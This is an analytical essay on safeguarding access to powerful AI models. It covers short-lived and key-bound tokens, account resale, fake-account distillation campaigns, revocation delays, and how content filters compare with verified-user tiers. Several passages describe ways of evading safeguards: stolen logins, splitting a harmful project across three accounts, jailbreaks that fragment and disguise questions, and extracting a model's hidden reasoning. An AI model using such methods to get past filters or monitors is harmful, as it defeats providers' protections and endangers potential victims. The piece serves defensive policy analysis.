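Limiting how long an API key lasts reduces the damage if someone steals it. Until December 15, Anthropic's Defense Access accepts only API keys that expire within seven days, and after that it will accept no API keys. The upper tiers already require organisations to turn API keys off. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation instead, in which a program proves its identity to get temporary credentials. But if a temporary credential is a bearer token, a thief can still use it until it expires.

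RFC 9449, an internet standard from 2023, makes a copied token useless by itself. It works with OAuth tokens:

1. The program creates a private and a public key, and uses them to ask for a token.
2. The authorisation server ties the token to a fingerprint of the public key.
3. For every request, the program signs a short proof with its private key. The proof includes the address it is contacting, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token.
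4. The service accepts the token only if the proof is valid and matches the key.

A thief who copies only the token can't sign a proof. If the thief also copies a recent proof, the service can reject that proof because it has already received the proof's unique number or because the proof is too old.

Malicious software on the tester's computer could still use her private key to sign the attacker's requests, even if it could not copy the key. This is harder than using a stolen API key from anywhere, since the attacker must keep control of her computer. A token bound to a key also doesn't show that the tester is the person using it.

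### Owners who sell or lend their accounts

A tester who wants to share her access can defeat all these protections without forging anything. She can pass the identity check with her own passport and selfie, then give someone her hardware key and its PIN. As Veriff explains, a single check can't detect a willing seller, because the face and the document are both genuine.

Ride-hailing companies already have this problem. In about a fifth of the repeat checks on existing drivers that Veriff flagged as suspicious, the face didn't match the driver who had signed up. Veriff thinks some drivers were sharing or renting out their accounts.

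Resellers also sell access to Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens* (Qian, 2026) describes "transfer stations", servers abroad that forward customers' requests through a pool of accounts. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for an ID and a live selfie. Qian reports that suppliers recruit people in poorer countries to pass such checks, but this report is based partly on informal conversations, so it is unclear how common the practice is. A similar trade arose earlier around Worldcoin, a project that verifies people by scanning their eyes. Sellers collected iris scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for less than $30 each.

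Okta calls static API keys "the currency of the gray market" and recommends short-lived tokens. These would stop people from reselling copied keys, but not necessarily from forwarding other people's prompts. Poison Claude, a service that Okta investigated, gave its 881 registered users keys to its own server, which sent their prompts on to Anthropic. A reseller like this could keep a token and its private key on the server and sign every request it forwarded. Anthropic would then receive valid signatures from the reseller, not from the person asking.

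Okta also says that hardware-bound passkeys can't be "farmed, shared, or bulk-provisioned". It had not yet seen them in any of the sign-up fraud campaigns it tracks. They probably hinder automated programs that open thousands of accounts, but a person can easily lend a physical key to someone else.

A provider can ask for another selfie at unexpected moments, which would catch someone who had sold an account and was no longer around to take one. A lender who stayed nearby could pass the check, but she would still risk losing her own access. A malicious insider doesn't need to borrow an account, because the insider's identity, job and hardware key are real.

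### Thousands of accounts, one user

The best evidence of mass fake accounts comes from distillation, training one model on the answers of another. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One reseller's network ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

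Anthropic said it was strengthening its checks on the types of account that people had most often exploited. Two months later, another campaign began. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed it to Alibaba and counted almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts and 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A daily limit strict enough to stop the average account in this campaign would also have stopped many honest users.

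In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of such campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the agencies described both fake accounts and single accounts used from many addresses. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

Anthropic linked some of the accounts through shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and traced some of DeepSeek's to individual researchers through request metadata. Distillation takes a huge number of requests, which gave Anthropic a great deal of evidence. Someone who wants three answers for a harmful project could use three accounts and leave hardly any pattern.

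Identity checks help because they force an attacker to find a new person or document for each account. Providers also have to keep a record of what they have already seen. In one case Veriff describes, fraudsters returned to a business 94 times on 18 days. They kept changing the name, face and date of birth on an ID but not the document number, which linked the attempts.

If each verified person cost $30, the price of a Worldcoin scan, 24,000 of them would cost $720,000. A large AI company could afford that, but that cost would deter most people who now open free accounts. An attacker who needs only three accounts would pay $90.

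### An illustrative screening calculation

Suppose 100,000 people apply for a verified-access programme and the provider checks only their identity documents. Let *a* be the false accept rate and *r* the false reject rate. An attacker with a forgery gets in with probability *a*. An attacker with a genuine document, whether their own or a willing seller's, gets in as often as an honest person does, with probability 1 − *r*. Then

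malicious users approved = *F* × *a* + *G* × (1 − *r*)

honest users refused = *H* × *r*

where *F* is the number of attackers with forgeries, *G* the number with genuine documents, and *H* the number of honest applicants.

The numbers of attackers below are invented. The 10% error rates come from the Department of Homeland Security's advice to choose systems with error rates below 10%. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* says this advice is now part of NIST's guidelines. The lenient checker has the error rates of one of the seven systems in the 2025 test, and the strict one is hypothetical.

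| Case | *F* | *G* | *a* | *r* | Malicious users approved | Honest users refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All attackers use forgeries** | 1,000 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 100 | 9,900 |
| **Half have genuine documents** | 500 | 500 | 10% | 10% | 500 | 9,900 |
| **Same attackers, lenient checker** | 500 | 500 | 13.8% | 0.6% | 566 | 594 |
| **Same attackers, strict checker** | 500 | 500 | 1% | 20% | 405 | 19,800 |
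| **A tenth as many attackers** | 50 | 50 | 10% | 10% | 50 | 9,990 |

The check keeps out 90% of attackers if they all use forgeries, but only 50% if half of them have genuine documents. In the second case, replacing the 10% checker with the strict one stops 95 more attackers but turns away another 9,900 honest people, about 104 for each additional attacker stopped. More than half of those 95 attackers had genuine documents, and the strict checker stopped them only because it refuses more genuine documents from everyone.

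The lenient checker looks like the better choice in this example. It admits 66 more attackers than the 10% checker, but refuses 9,306 fewer honest people. A provider might still prefer the stricter checker if one attacker could cause a catastrophe.

The result also depends on the share of attackers. If that share were a tenth as large, the 10% checker would turn away about 200 honest people for each attacker it kept out.

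Retries let more forgers through, along with more honest applicants. If each forger's attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, about 41% of forgers would get in within five tries, and almost every honest applicant would pass. Real attempts aren't independent, since a bad forgery may fail for the same reason each time. Veriff found that 55% of refusals for fraud led to another attempt within 90 days. About half of these attempts were at the same business, and 62% of that half came within an hour. Some retries may have come from honest people whom the software had refused by mistake.

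Adding a check on applicants' work would help most against attackers with genuine documents. Someone a reseller recruits to take a selfie probably has no security accreditation, but many honest volunteers don't have one either.

### What a credential costs an attacker

Rewording a prompt takes little besides time, and an attacker whose account gets banned can open another. Against the best filters, though, finding a wording that works can take a long time, as Anthropic's tests of its exchange classifier showed. Once a provider learns of a trick, it can also retrain the classifier, and the attacker then has to find a new one.

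For a tier that requires only an ID and a description of the applicant's work, buying a verified identity could be easier than spending weeks trying to get past a classifier. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a shop that sold TikTok accounts for about $3.20 each and advertised some as already identity-verified. Veriff reports that criminals can rent fraud tools for $120 for ten days. These prices come from other markets, and an account approved for Daybreak or Anthropic's programme would probably cost more.

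The evidence for Red Team Access is much harder to buy, so an attacker would have to plan far ahead or recruit real professionals, unless they stole an approved firm's credentials.

A successful trick usually gets answers to particular questions, whereas a stolen credential unlocks everything in its tier without any need to disguise the requests. The thief also needs only one careless person among all the approved users. Suppose each user has a 1% chance per year of losing control of their credentials, independently of the others. In an organisation with 75 users, the limit for Red Team Access, the chance that at least one does so is

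1 − 0.99⁷⁵ ≈ 53%

With 25 users, the limit for Specialized Access, it is about 22%.

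## Revocation: withdrawing permission already given

If an organisation with 75 approved users has about an even chance each year that one of them loses control of a credential, its provider should plan to revoke credentials, which means withdrawing permission it has already granted. The provider also needs to revoke some credentials even if nobody has stolen them, for example when a tester leaves her firm or the bank ends its test.

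### Four ways to revoke access

The simplest way to revoke permission is to delete an entry from a list. If a provider keeps an access-control list for help with exploits, it can remove the tester's name, and her next request fails. Revoking an ordinary API key works in much the same way, because the key is a string that the provider looks up in its records. Once the provider deletes the record, the tester still has the string, but it no longer grants access.

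A service can check a signed token without contacting the issuer, so it will keep accepting the token even after the issuer deletes its own record of it. The issuer can instead give each token a short lifetime and refuse to renew it.

A service can also ask the issuer whether the token is still valid each time someone uses it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) describes how to do this with OAuth. The bank's gateway sends the token to the authorisation server, which replies that the token is active or inactive. A token is normally inactive if it has expired or someone has revoked it. Asking every time adds traffic, so the gateway may store a reply and reuse it for a while. If someone revokes the token during that time, the gateway will keep accepting it until it asks again. Richer notes that highly sensitive services can choose not to store replies.

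The fourth way is to put a removable link between the user and the resource. Critics of capabilities used to argue that nobody could withdraw access given through one, since the holder keeps the reference and needs nothing else. Miller and colleagues call this the "irrevocability myth". In their answer, Alice wants to give Bob access to Carol, but only for now:

1. Alice creates a forwarder, F, and a control for it, R.
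2. She gives Bob a reference to F and keeps R for herself.
3. When Bob sends a message to F, it passes through R to Carol, so Bob can use F as if it were Carol.
4. To end his access, Alice tells R to stop forwarding, and R drops its reference to Carol.

The critics were right that Alice can't take back Bob's reference to F. He still has it, but it is now useless because she has revoked the access it gave him.

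The idea comes from Redell's *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* (1974). Redell also considered finding and weakening every copy of a capability, but that fails if copies have reached programs outside the owner's control, and even copies within reach can move during the search. Banning copies would make the search easy, but programs could then hardly share anything. Redell's links avoid both problems and allow partial revocation, such as reducing "read and write" to "read". A model provider does something similar when it moves a team to a lower tier.

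Peter Gutmann, replying to Miller and colleagues on a cryptography mailing list in 2015, objected that anyone can "demolish" myths with carefully chosen examples and solutions that need not work in practice. Forwarders do add a step to every access, but two operating systems, KeyKOS and EROS, used them and reduced the extra work by remembering where each link led. The extra work should matter even less to a model provider, whose servers already handle every request and do far more work to answer it than to look up a permission.

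### Revoking one link in a chain

Each party in the bank's delegation chain could put its own forwarder in front of the access it passes on. If the tester turned hers off, her agent and its sub-agent would lose access to the payroll server, while she and her firm would keep theirs. If the bank turned its forwarder off, everyone would lose access. Neither the tester nor the bank would need to know who was further down the chain. In Redell's design, the last user has only the access that every party in the chain still permits, so nobody lower down can restore access that a party higher up has removed.

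But suppose a second tester has also given the sub-agent access to the server. Turning off the first tester's link leaves the second tester's link open. Redell considers this the right result, because one person's change of mind shouldn't cancel another person's grant. If the bank wants to stop the sub-agent, though, it has to find and turn off both links or cut off access at a point that both depend on.

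How cancelling an OAuth token affects the rest of the chain depends on the server. Under the standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, which Dronia and Scurtescu (2013) helped write, cancelling a token also cancels other tokens from the same grant "if applicable". An earlier draft, which Wubben (2012) discussed on the standard's mailing list, left the effect on related tokens to the server's policy. The testing firm therefore has to find out whether cancelling the tester's token would also cancel the tokens her agents got in exchange for it.

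Sometimes the only practical way to revoke a permission is to revoke the access it was derived from. For short-term Amazon Bedrock keys, AWS's *Handle compromised long-term and short-term Amazon Bedrock API keys* tells customers to invalidate the session that generated the key.

The bank could revoke a macaroon by replacing the secret root key, which would make every signature in the chain fail, but this would also cut off people the bank still trusts. The firm's login service could remove only the tester by no longer confirming that she is logged in. Her token and her agents' tokens would then stop working when the last confirmation expired, because they all carry the same condition.

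### The exposure window

How long a thief can use a stolen credential depends on three things:

exposure = *D* + *S* + *L*

*D* is the time it takes someone to detect the misuse, *S* is the time the revocation takes to spread through the provider's systems, and *L* is any remaining life of a token that nobody rechecks.

Suppose a thief copies a seven-day key one day after the provider issues it, and the firm notices two days later. If the provider never rechecks the key, the firm can do nothing but wait out the other four days, so the exposure is 2 + 0 + 4 = 6 days. If the provider checks the key at each use and a deletion takes 15 minutes to spread, the exposure is two days and 15 minutes. The result changes with the time of detection:

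| Firm notices the theft | Seven-day key, never rechecked | Seven-day key, checked at each use | Key with no expiry, checked at each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After 10 minutes** | 6 days | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| **After 2 days** | 6 days | 2 days 15 minutes | 2 days 15 minutes |
| **Never** | 6 days | 6 days | No limit |

Expiry limits the use of a stolen key even if nobody detects the theft, whereas checking the key at each use helps only if someone does. If thefts are equally likely at any point in a key's life, a thief can use an unchecked seven-day key for three and a half days on average. But a thief who still has access to the firm's computer can copy the next key too.

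Anthropic's seven-day limit on Defense Access keys mainly guards against unnoticed theft, because an owner who suspects a theft can delete the key. According to Anthropic's *API key best practices*, the code-sharing site GitHub also scans public projects for Claude keys and immediately reports any it finds to Anthropic. Anthropic then deactivates them automatically, without anyone having to read a prompt.

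### How long a deleted key keeps working

Large providers run many servers, and a deletion reaches some later than others. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, measured this delay for keys with access to Google's Gemini models. In each of ten trials, he and his colleagues at the security company Aikido deleted a key and then sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The last successful request came about 8 to 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of about 16. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another.

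In further tests from servers in the United States and Europe, about half the requests succeeded over the whole window. At that success rate, a thief sending four requests a second could get about 1,900 replies in 16 minutes. A thief who wanted only three answers for a harmful project would need a few seconds.

The delay seems avoidable even at Google's size. Deletion took full effect in about a minute for a newer type of Gemini key and in about five seconds for a Google service account key. Google at first declined to fix the slower keys, but reopened the bug report in May 2026 and gave it top priority.

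Even a short delay before revocation takes effect can matter if someone can use the key to create other credentials. Leon describes earlier work by Eduard Agavriloae, who found that deleted Amazon keys worked for another four seconds, during which a thief could use them to create new ones. Whoever revokes a stolen key should therefore also look for credentials that the thief made with it.

### Replacing static keys

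When Anthropic stops accepting API keys for Defense Access on December 15, programs can use temporary tokens instead. A program gets one through Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* by presenting an identity token from its own organisation's login system. The Anthropic token lasts one hour by default, but an administrator can set it to last between 60 seconds and 24 hours. If the organisation stops issuing identity tokens to the program, the program can't get another Anthropic token.

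The Anthropic token can last up to twice the remaining life of the identity token used to obtain it, so an identity token with 10 minutes left could produce an Anthropic token that lasts 20. OpenAI has a similar system for its programming agent, Codex, but the tokens for Codex last at most an hour and never outlast the identity token.

The companies also differ in how they treat tokens already issued. Suppose a program gets a one-hour token at 9:00, and at 9:10 the firm withdraws the rule that allowed it. Anthropic's *Archive Federation Rule* states that new exchanges stop immediately but existing tokens remain valid until they expire, here at 10:00. According to OpenAI's *Codex federation rule reference*, disabling a rule also revokes the tokens issued under it. OpenAI does not revoke tokens when an administrator edits a rule, so narrowing a program's permission can take effect later than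 ending it.

OpenAI's approach is better in an emergency, although a firm using Anthropic may have other ways to stop the program, such as turning off Defense Access for the program's workspace. A one-hour limit is still much better than seven days if the thief has copied only the token, but a thief who controls the program can use it to keep requesting new tokens until someone notices.

### Losing access without misusing it

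A provider can also make access depend on a condition and revoke it automatically when the condition fails. Individuals can lose access to OpenAI's Daybreak if they turn off Advanced Account Security or no longer have a qualifying hardware key on the account. They keep their ordinary ChatGPT account and old chats. This rule doesn't rely on anyone noticing misuse, and it would work against a thief who weakened an account's protection to keep control of it.

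After fixing the problem, the user has to verify their identity again to regain access, and OpenAI may refuse them. Access can also end for reasons unrelated to security. In a forum post, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* (2026), a user reported losing access on July 7 because their paid plan was no longer eligible. They said they paid for a new plan and tried several times to verify again, but didn't get a clear decision.

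When an organisation changes which API projects can use Daybreak, the change can take up to 15 minutes to spread. Changes to Codex users' roles take about 10 minutes. An administrator who turns Daybreak off because of a theft should allow for that delay.

On August 19, 2026, several individual users of Daybreak Blue found that they had lost access. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one said they had used it for more than a month and another for one day. OpenAI replied that a technical issue had affected a limited number of users, who would have to verify again. Several then reported that they were rejected when they tried to do so, and some said they were locked out after three attempts. Support staff told one user that they could not restore the earlier approval.

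OpenAI later said it had fixed a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts, and it apologised. It did not say whether the fault had let in people who should have failed, though that might explain some of the later refusals. The thread also can't show how common the problem was, since people who passed the second check had little reason to post.

A grace period would have let honest defenders keep working while they verified again, but it would also have left access open to anyone the fault had wrongly approved. OpenAI could reasonably have suspended accounts with suspicious activity immediately and given the others a week. For a stolen credential, immediate suspension is clearly better, because the rightful owner can get a new one.

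### Answers that nobody can recall

Revocation stops future answers, but the user keeps the ones already given. If the tester received a working exploit on Monday and lost her access on Tuesday, she could still use the exploit on Wednesday or send it to a friend.

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) studied a related difficulty. A customer gives confidential data to a program that someone else wrote, and wants to be sure that it won't pass the data to the program's owner. The program could store the data until its owner asks for it, or write it to a file that the owner can read. It could also hide information in the customer's bill, or vary how heavily it uses the computer in a pattern that another program can detect.

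To confine the program, the system has to stop it from remembering anything between uses and from calling any program that is neither trusted nor confined itself. The customer also has to control what the program puts into channels such as the bill. A model provider is in the position of Lampson's customer, where the answer is the confidential data and the user is the program. The provider can't impose any of these conditions on a person, who will remember the answer and can tell anyone.

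A capability is easier to withdraw than text already sent, because it works only while the system accepts it. Redell points out that sending someone the bits that make up a capability does not give them the capability. But someone who receives the text of a laboratory protocol has the whole protocol and can use it without the provider's cooperation.

The provider can at least limit what leaves its systems. Lampson suggests restricting the form of the bill so that it can carry only a few bits or tens of bits of hidden information. Some products apply a similar restriction by returning a list of software flaws instead of letting the user prompt the model, though such a list reveals far more than a few bits.

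Revocation can stop an agent partway through a task, because the agent needs the model for each new step. Suppose the tester's agent has completed 40 of the 200 steps in an attack when the provider revokes her access. The provider can refuse the next call to the model, and the bank's gateway can refuse the next connection. The remaining 160 steps then don't happen, unless the tester carries them out herself or gives the agent's notes to another model. Revocation won't remove a program that the agent has already installed on the server.

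Revocation therefore protects best against harm that needs a model's help from beginning to end. It does least when one answer is enough.

### Noticing misuse by an approved user

Detecting misuse is often the longest part of the exposure window, and its difficulty depends on who is misusing the access. A stolen key may turn up on GitHub or be used from an unfamiliar network. An approved tester who decides to attack someone uses her own account, hardware key and office network. Her requests may come at unusual times or suddenly increase in volume, but the main change is in what she asks for.

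This is why Anthropic normally requires data retention and human review in its Cyber Verification Program. If an organisation were exempt from retention, Anthropic would have no stored conversations to examine later, so it would have to notice the misuse as it happened or hear about it from someone else.

Reading requests won't reveal every misuse. For example, a question may fit the tester's job even though she is asking it for a friend. Lampson observes that a program that does its job badly leaves evidence in its results, while one that leaks data usually leaves no sign.

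A provider that replaced filters entirely and read no requests or outputs might learn that an approved user was misusing an exploit only after a victim reported a break-in and investigators traced the code back to the model. If that took three months, cutting the time a revocation takes to spread from 15 minutes to five seconds would make almost no difference.

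## What content filters still have to do

Late detection is only one cost of reading no requests. To find the others, we can put the same five requests through four designs:

- **Filter only:** everyone uses the same strong model behind the same filter.
- **Authority only:** approved users get the strong model with no filter. Everyone else gets a weaker model that lacks the dangerous abilities, so it has no filter either.
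- **Authority sets the filter:** software labels requests by subject, and the user's credentials determine which subjects are open. A few kinds of request stay closed to everyone.
- **Separated abilities:** one model keeps restricted knowledge in modules, as GRAM does, and the server switches on the modules that the user's credentials allow. Nothing reads the text.

Anthropic and OpenAI adjust their content filters to a user's authorization, while Google has moved closer to relying on authorization alone. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that Google's Fairwind Program gives vetted defenders the Gemini 4 Argon model without cybersecurity guardrails.

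### Five requests

A vaccine researcher with a biosafety certificate asks about viral surface proteins. A student with an ordinary account asks for an exploit to confirm a flaw in her own server. An approved red team asks for a program that would wipe every computer its client owns, a request banned for everyone. Someone who has stolen the team's login asks for exploits. An attacker splits a harmful project into three innocent-looking questions and asks them from three ordinary accounts.

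The table assumes that filters recognise subjects correctly, that modules separate cleanly, and that the filter-only provider is strict, since it can't tell its users apart.

| | Filter only | Authority only | Authority sets the filter | Separated abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Certified researcher** | Refuses | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| **Student with her own server** | Refuses | Weaker model tries | Refuses, but she can apply for access | Model tries without its cybersecurity module |
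| **Red team's banned request** | Refuses | Answers | Refuses | Answers |
| **Thief with an approved login** | Refuses, as for anyone | Answers | Answers what the team's tier allows | Answers |
| **Project split over three accounts** | Answers each question | Answers what the weaker model can | Answers unless a question needs a credential | Answers what the model can without its modules |

Loosening the filter in the first design would help the researcher and the student, but it would help attackers just as much. Only the design in which the user's authority determines how strict the filter is lets the model answer the researcher and still refuse the request for the wiping program.

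Credentials are not enough in the other three rows, because the student has none, the thief has the right ones, and the attacker with three accounts may not need any. A provider therefore still needs content filters to enforce universal bans, serve people who never verify, and detect misuse by approved users. Misuse spread over several accounts is a problem for all four designs.

### Bans that apply to everyone

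A provider can write a universal ban as an empty column in the access matrix, but it still has to recognise which requests belong there. It could instead leave the forbidden knowledge out of the model. That might work for rare knowledge about weapons, but not for the wiping program, which mostly needs the ability to delete files, as ordinary backup software does.

Cunningham and colleagues have published the most detailed tests of filters for this job. Their classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They considered an attack a serious weakness if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. An answer counted as detailed if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer.

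| System | Serious weaknesses found | Per million attempts | Computing cost, compared with the first row | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 19 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 5 | 9 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 1 | 5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The first row shows a rebuilt version of the 2025 design, which is why it refused less traffic than the 0.38% reported for the original. Anthropic reports that the original raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The final system costs much less to run because its probe sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

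The fall in cost is better established than the fall in weaknesses. The last three rows each show only one to five weaknesses, so chance could explain the differences between them. The attackers in these tests also weren't always the best available. With considerable effort and automated tools, experts outside the bounty programme found methods that worked against the two-stage system on all the test questions. Anthropic says US and UK government testers also found weaknesses in its classifiers before and after release.

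An attack that gets past a content filter can still make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that break up a question and disguise the answer. On difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and 32% with the other. Someone who steals an approved account can ask directly and avoid this loss.

The evidence on cybersecurity is less precise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says the company had found no critical-severity jailbreak in Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more readily than Claude Opus 5's.

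Anthropic's billing rules also suggest that its cybersecurity classifiers flag harmless requests more often than some of its other classifiers do. Customers pay for requests that the biology classifier blocks before the model responds, which makes it expensive for attackers to keep testing that filter. Anthropic says it chose biology and two other categories, which did not include cybersecurity, for this rule because they had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026.

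Approved users have more permissive outer filters, so more depends on the model's own refusals. According to the system card, Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5. In tests of single harmful requests, it also gave undesirable responses somewhat more often than recent Claude models. If the red team added that its client had agreed to the wipe, the model might accept the claim. A separate classifier that enforces the ban regardless of such claims would be a useful second check.

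### People who never verify

Most people who use a language model have no reason to apply for special access. A filter lets a provider offer them a strong model while withholding its most dangerous uses. Anthropic said it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked so that people in other fields could start using the model while the company improved the classifier. With access control alone, those people would have had to use a weaker model for everything, including essays and tax questions.

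A filter can also separate parts of a subject that need different treatment. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 blocked. The student can therefore ask it to find the flaw in her server's software, though it may refuse to write an exploit to confirm the flaw.

How often filters obstruct ordinary users depends heavily on how broadly the provider sets them. According to Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Models News*, Anthropic's early figure for Fable 5 was that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a switch to a less able model. That could be far more than the 0.05% of traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged. The figures aren't directly comparable, because one session can contain many requests and Fable 5's filters covered much more than weapons.

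Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day, 50 of them are harmful, and its filter catches all 50. If the filter flags 0.05% of traffic, it flags 5,000 requests, and 4,950 of those come from honest users. About 99% of the flagged requests would be false alarms, even though the filter classified 99.95% of all requests correctly.

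### What verification does to the cost of a false alarm

When a filter blocks honest users, they can reword the request, use another model or give up. Verification gives some of them a fourth option, which affects how strict the filter should be.

Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the harm from answering it if it is, and *C* the cost of refusing it if it is not. Refusing is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

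*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Without verification, *C* is simply the cost of a final refusal, *c*. If a share *v* of the honest users who get refused can verify themselves at a cost of *k*, the average cost becomes

*C* = *vk* + (1 − *v*)*c*

Suppose *H* is 1,000, *c* is 10 and *k* is 1. Without verification, the provider should refuse any request with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful. If 80% of honest users can verify, *C* falls to 2.8 and the threshold to about 0.28%, so the filter can be much stricter. If only 10% can verify, *C* is 9.1 and the threshold is 0.9%, almost the same as without verification.

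These numbers are invented, but they show that a verification programme justifies a stricter default only if the people the filter blocks can realistically pass the check. Professional security testers often can. The student could apply for Anthropic's Defense Access as an individual, but Anthropic doesn't offer it on the Free plan, so she might have to pay for a subscription first. People who can't verify have no way around the extra refusals from a stricter filter.

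Verification is less of a burden for regular users than it looks, because they do it once and benefit each time they ask. The vaccine researcher might avoid hundreds of refusals with one application, but someone with a single question may decide that applying isn't worth the trouble.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced stronger safeguards for all users together with a trial of verified access for defenders. A provider that offers verified access might feel less pressure to fix false alarms, since it can tell blocked users to apply for access. Anthropic's work on biology is some evidence against this, because the company sharply reduced mistaken blocks while also planning access for researchers.

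Verifying users doesn't help when a filter wrongly flags a request as one that is banned for everyone. If the filter misclassifies a backup program as a data-wiping program, no credential will unblock the request. The provider therefore has a strong reason to keep the list of banned requests short and to train its most accurate classifiers to detect them.

### Misuse that shows only across many requests

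The thief in the table might request only what the team's tier allows. A filter that checks each exchange separately has no basis for blocking an exploit request from an account with permission to develop exploits. To detect the theft, the provider has to compare the request with the account's usual activity.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that some of the misuse the company has seen involved stolen customer credentials, and that the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. Checking each exchange and then deleting it would not reveal the pattern, so Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days with Fable 5.

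Many customers in regulated industries found this hard to accept, which is why Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It automatically examines a moving window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and sends any warnings to the customer, whose own staff investigate. The system entered public beta in November, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026).

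Sending warnings to an organization's managers suits a bank with a dishonest employee or a stolen login, because the bank wants to know about the misuse. It would work badly for a front company whose managers are the attackers. Anthropic's announcement gives no error rates, so it is unclear how much misuse the software catches.

Linking separate accounts is harder. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that tricked its models into reproducing their hidden reasoning, the working a model does before it answers. The operators did this through conversations with the models, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that the operation used more than 15,000 accounts. OpenAI linked a central group of them to the Chinese company Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) notes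 in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this.

OpenAI found activity from as early as the first week of July and announced the disruption on September 30. It now bans whole networks of linked accounts, sometimes tens of thousands in a week, according to a Chinese technology report, 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). This makes a large operation harder to run, but an honest user could lose an account because it appears connected to others.

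None of this would do much against the attacker who splits a project into three questions and sends each from a different account. Sun and colleagues proved that the questions can look exactly like ones sent by three strangers. If none of the answers requires a credential, every design in the table would allow the project.

### Open-weight models and the value of a delay

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a filter, trail the strongest closed models by some months. Critics can therefore argue that any restriction on a closed model works only temporarily, because an attacker has no reason to steal a login or disguise a prompt once an open model can write the same exploit.

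There is good evidence that some restrictions already provide little protection. Marshall and colleagues found that the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 gives substantive answers to nearly all the biology questions they think models should refuse to answer for the general public. During the June dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic found that Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could write the same exploit demonstration that had worried the US government.

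Distillation could shorten the gap further, and the distilled model need not have the original's safeguards. 新智元 describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained some copies of a small model on a stronger model's full reasoning and others on the summaries and answers that users see. The copies trained on full reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests. Hiding the reasoning should therefore slow imitators down, but the operators of the 15,000 accounts were trying to extract that hidden reasoning.

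This objection applies equally to filters and credentials, since both work only on the provider's own servers. It is a reason to review restrictions regularly, whichever method enforces them. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks takes account of this, since one of its four criteria is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. By the same reasoning, once an open model gives an answer, a provider may do better to unblock it for honest users.

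Defenders reply that a few months can be valuable. Project Glasswing identified more than 10,000 high-severity vulnerabilities in participants' code between its start in early April and June 2, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026). Researchers using GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown. Shao reports that this was more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. Four months of progress can therefore greatly change what a model finds, so even a short lead may let defenders find flaws that attackers' tools still miss.

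The lead helps only if someone fixes the flaws before it runs out. O’Shei mentions an automated OpenAI system that found and patched hundreds of Linux vulnerabilities, which suggests models can speed up repairs as well as discovery. But Linux has far more support than most open-source projects, so repairs elsewhere may be slower.

A delay helps defenders less in biology than in software security, because vaccines take much longer to develop than most software updates. Restricting help with virology could still postpone an attack, and approved researchers could use that time to work on vaccines and treatments.
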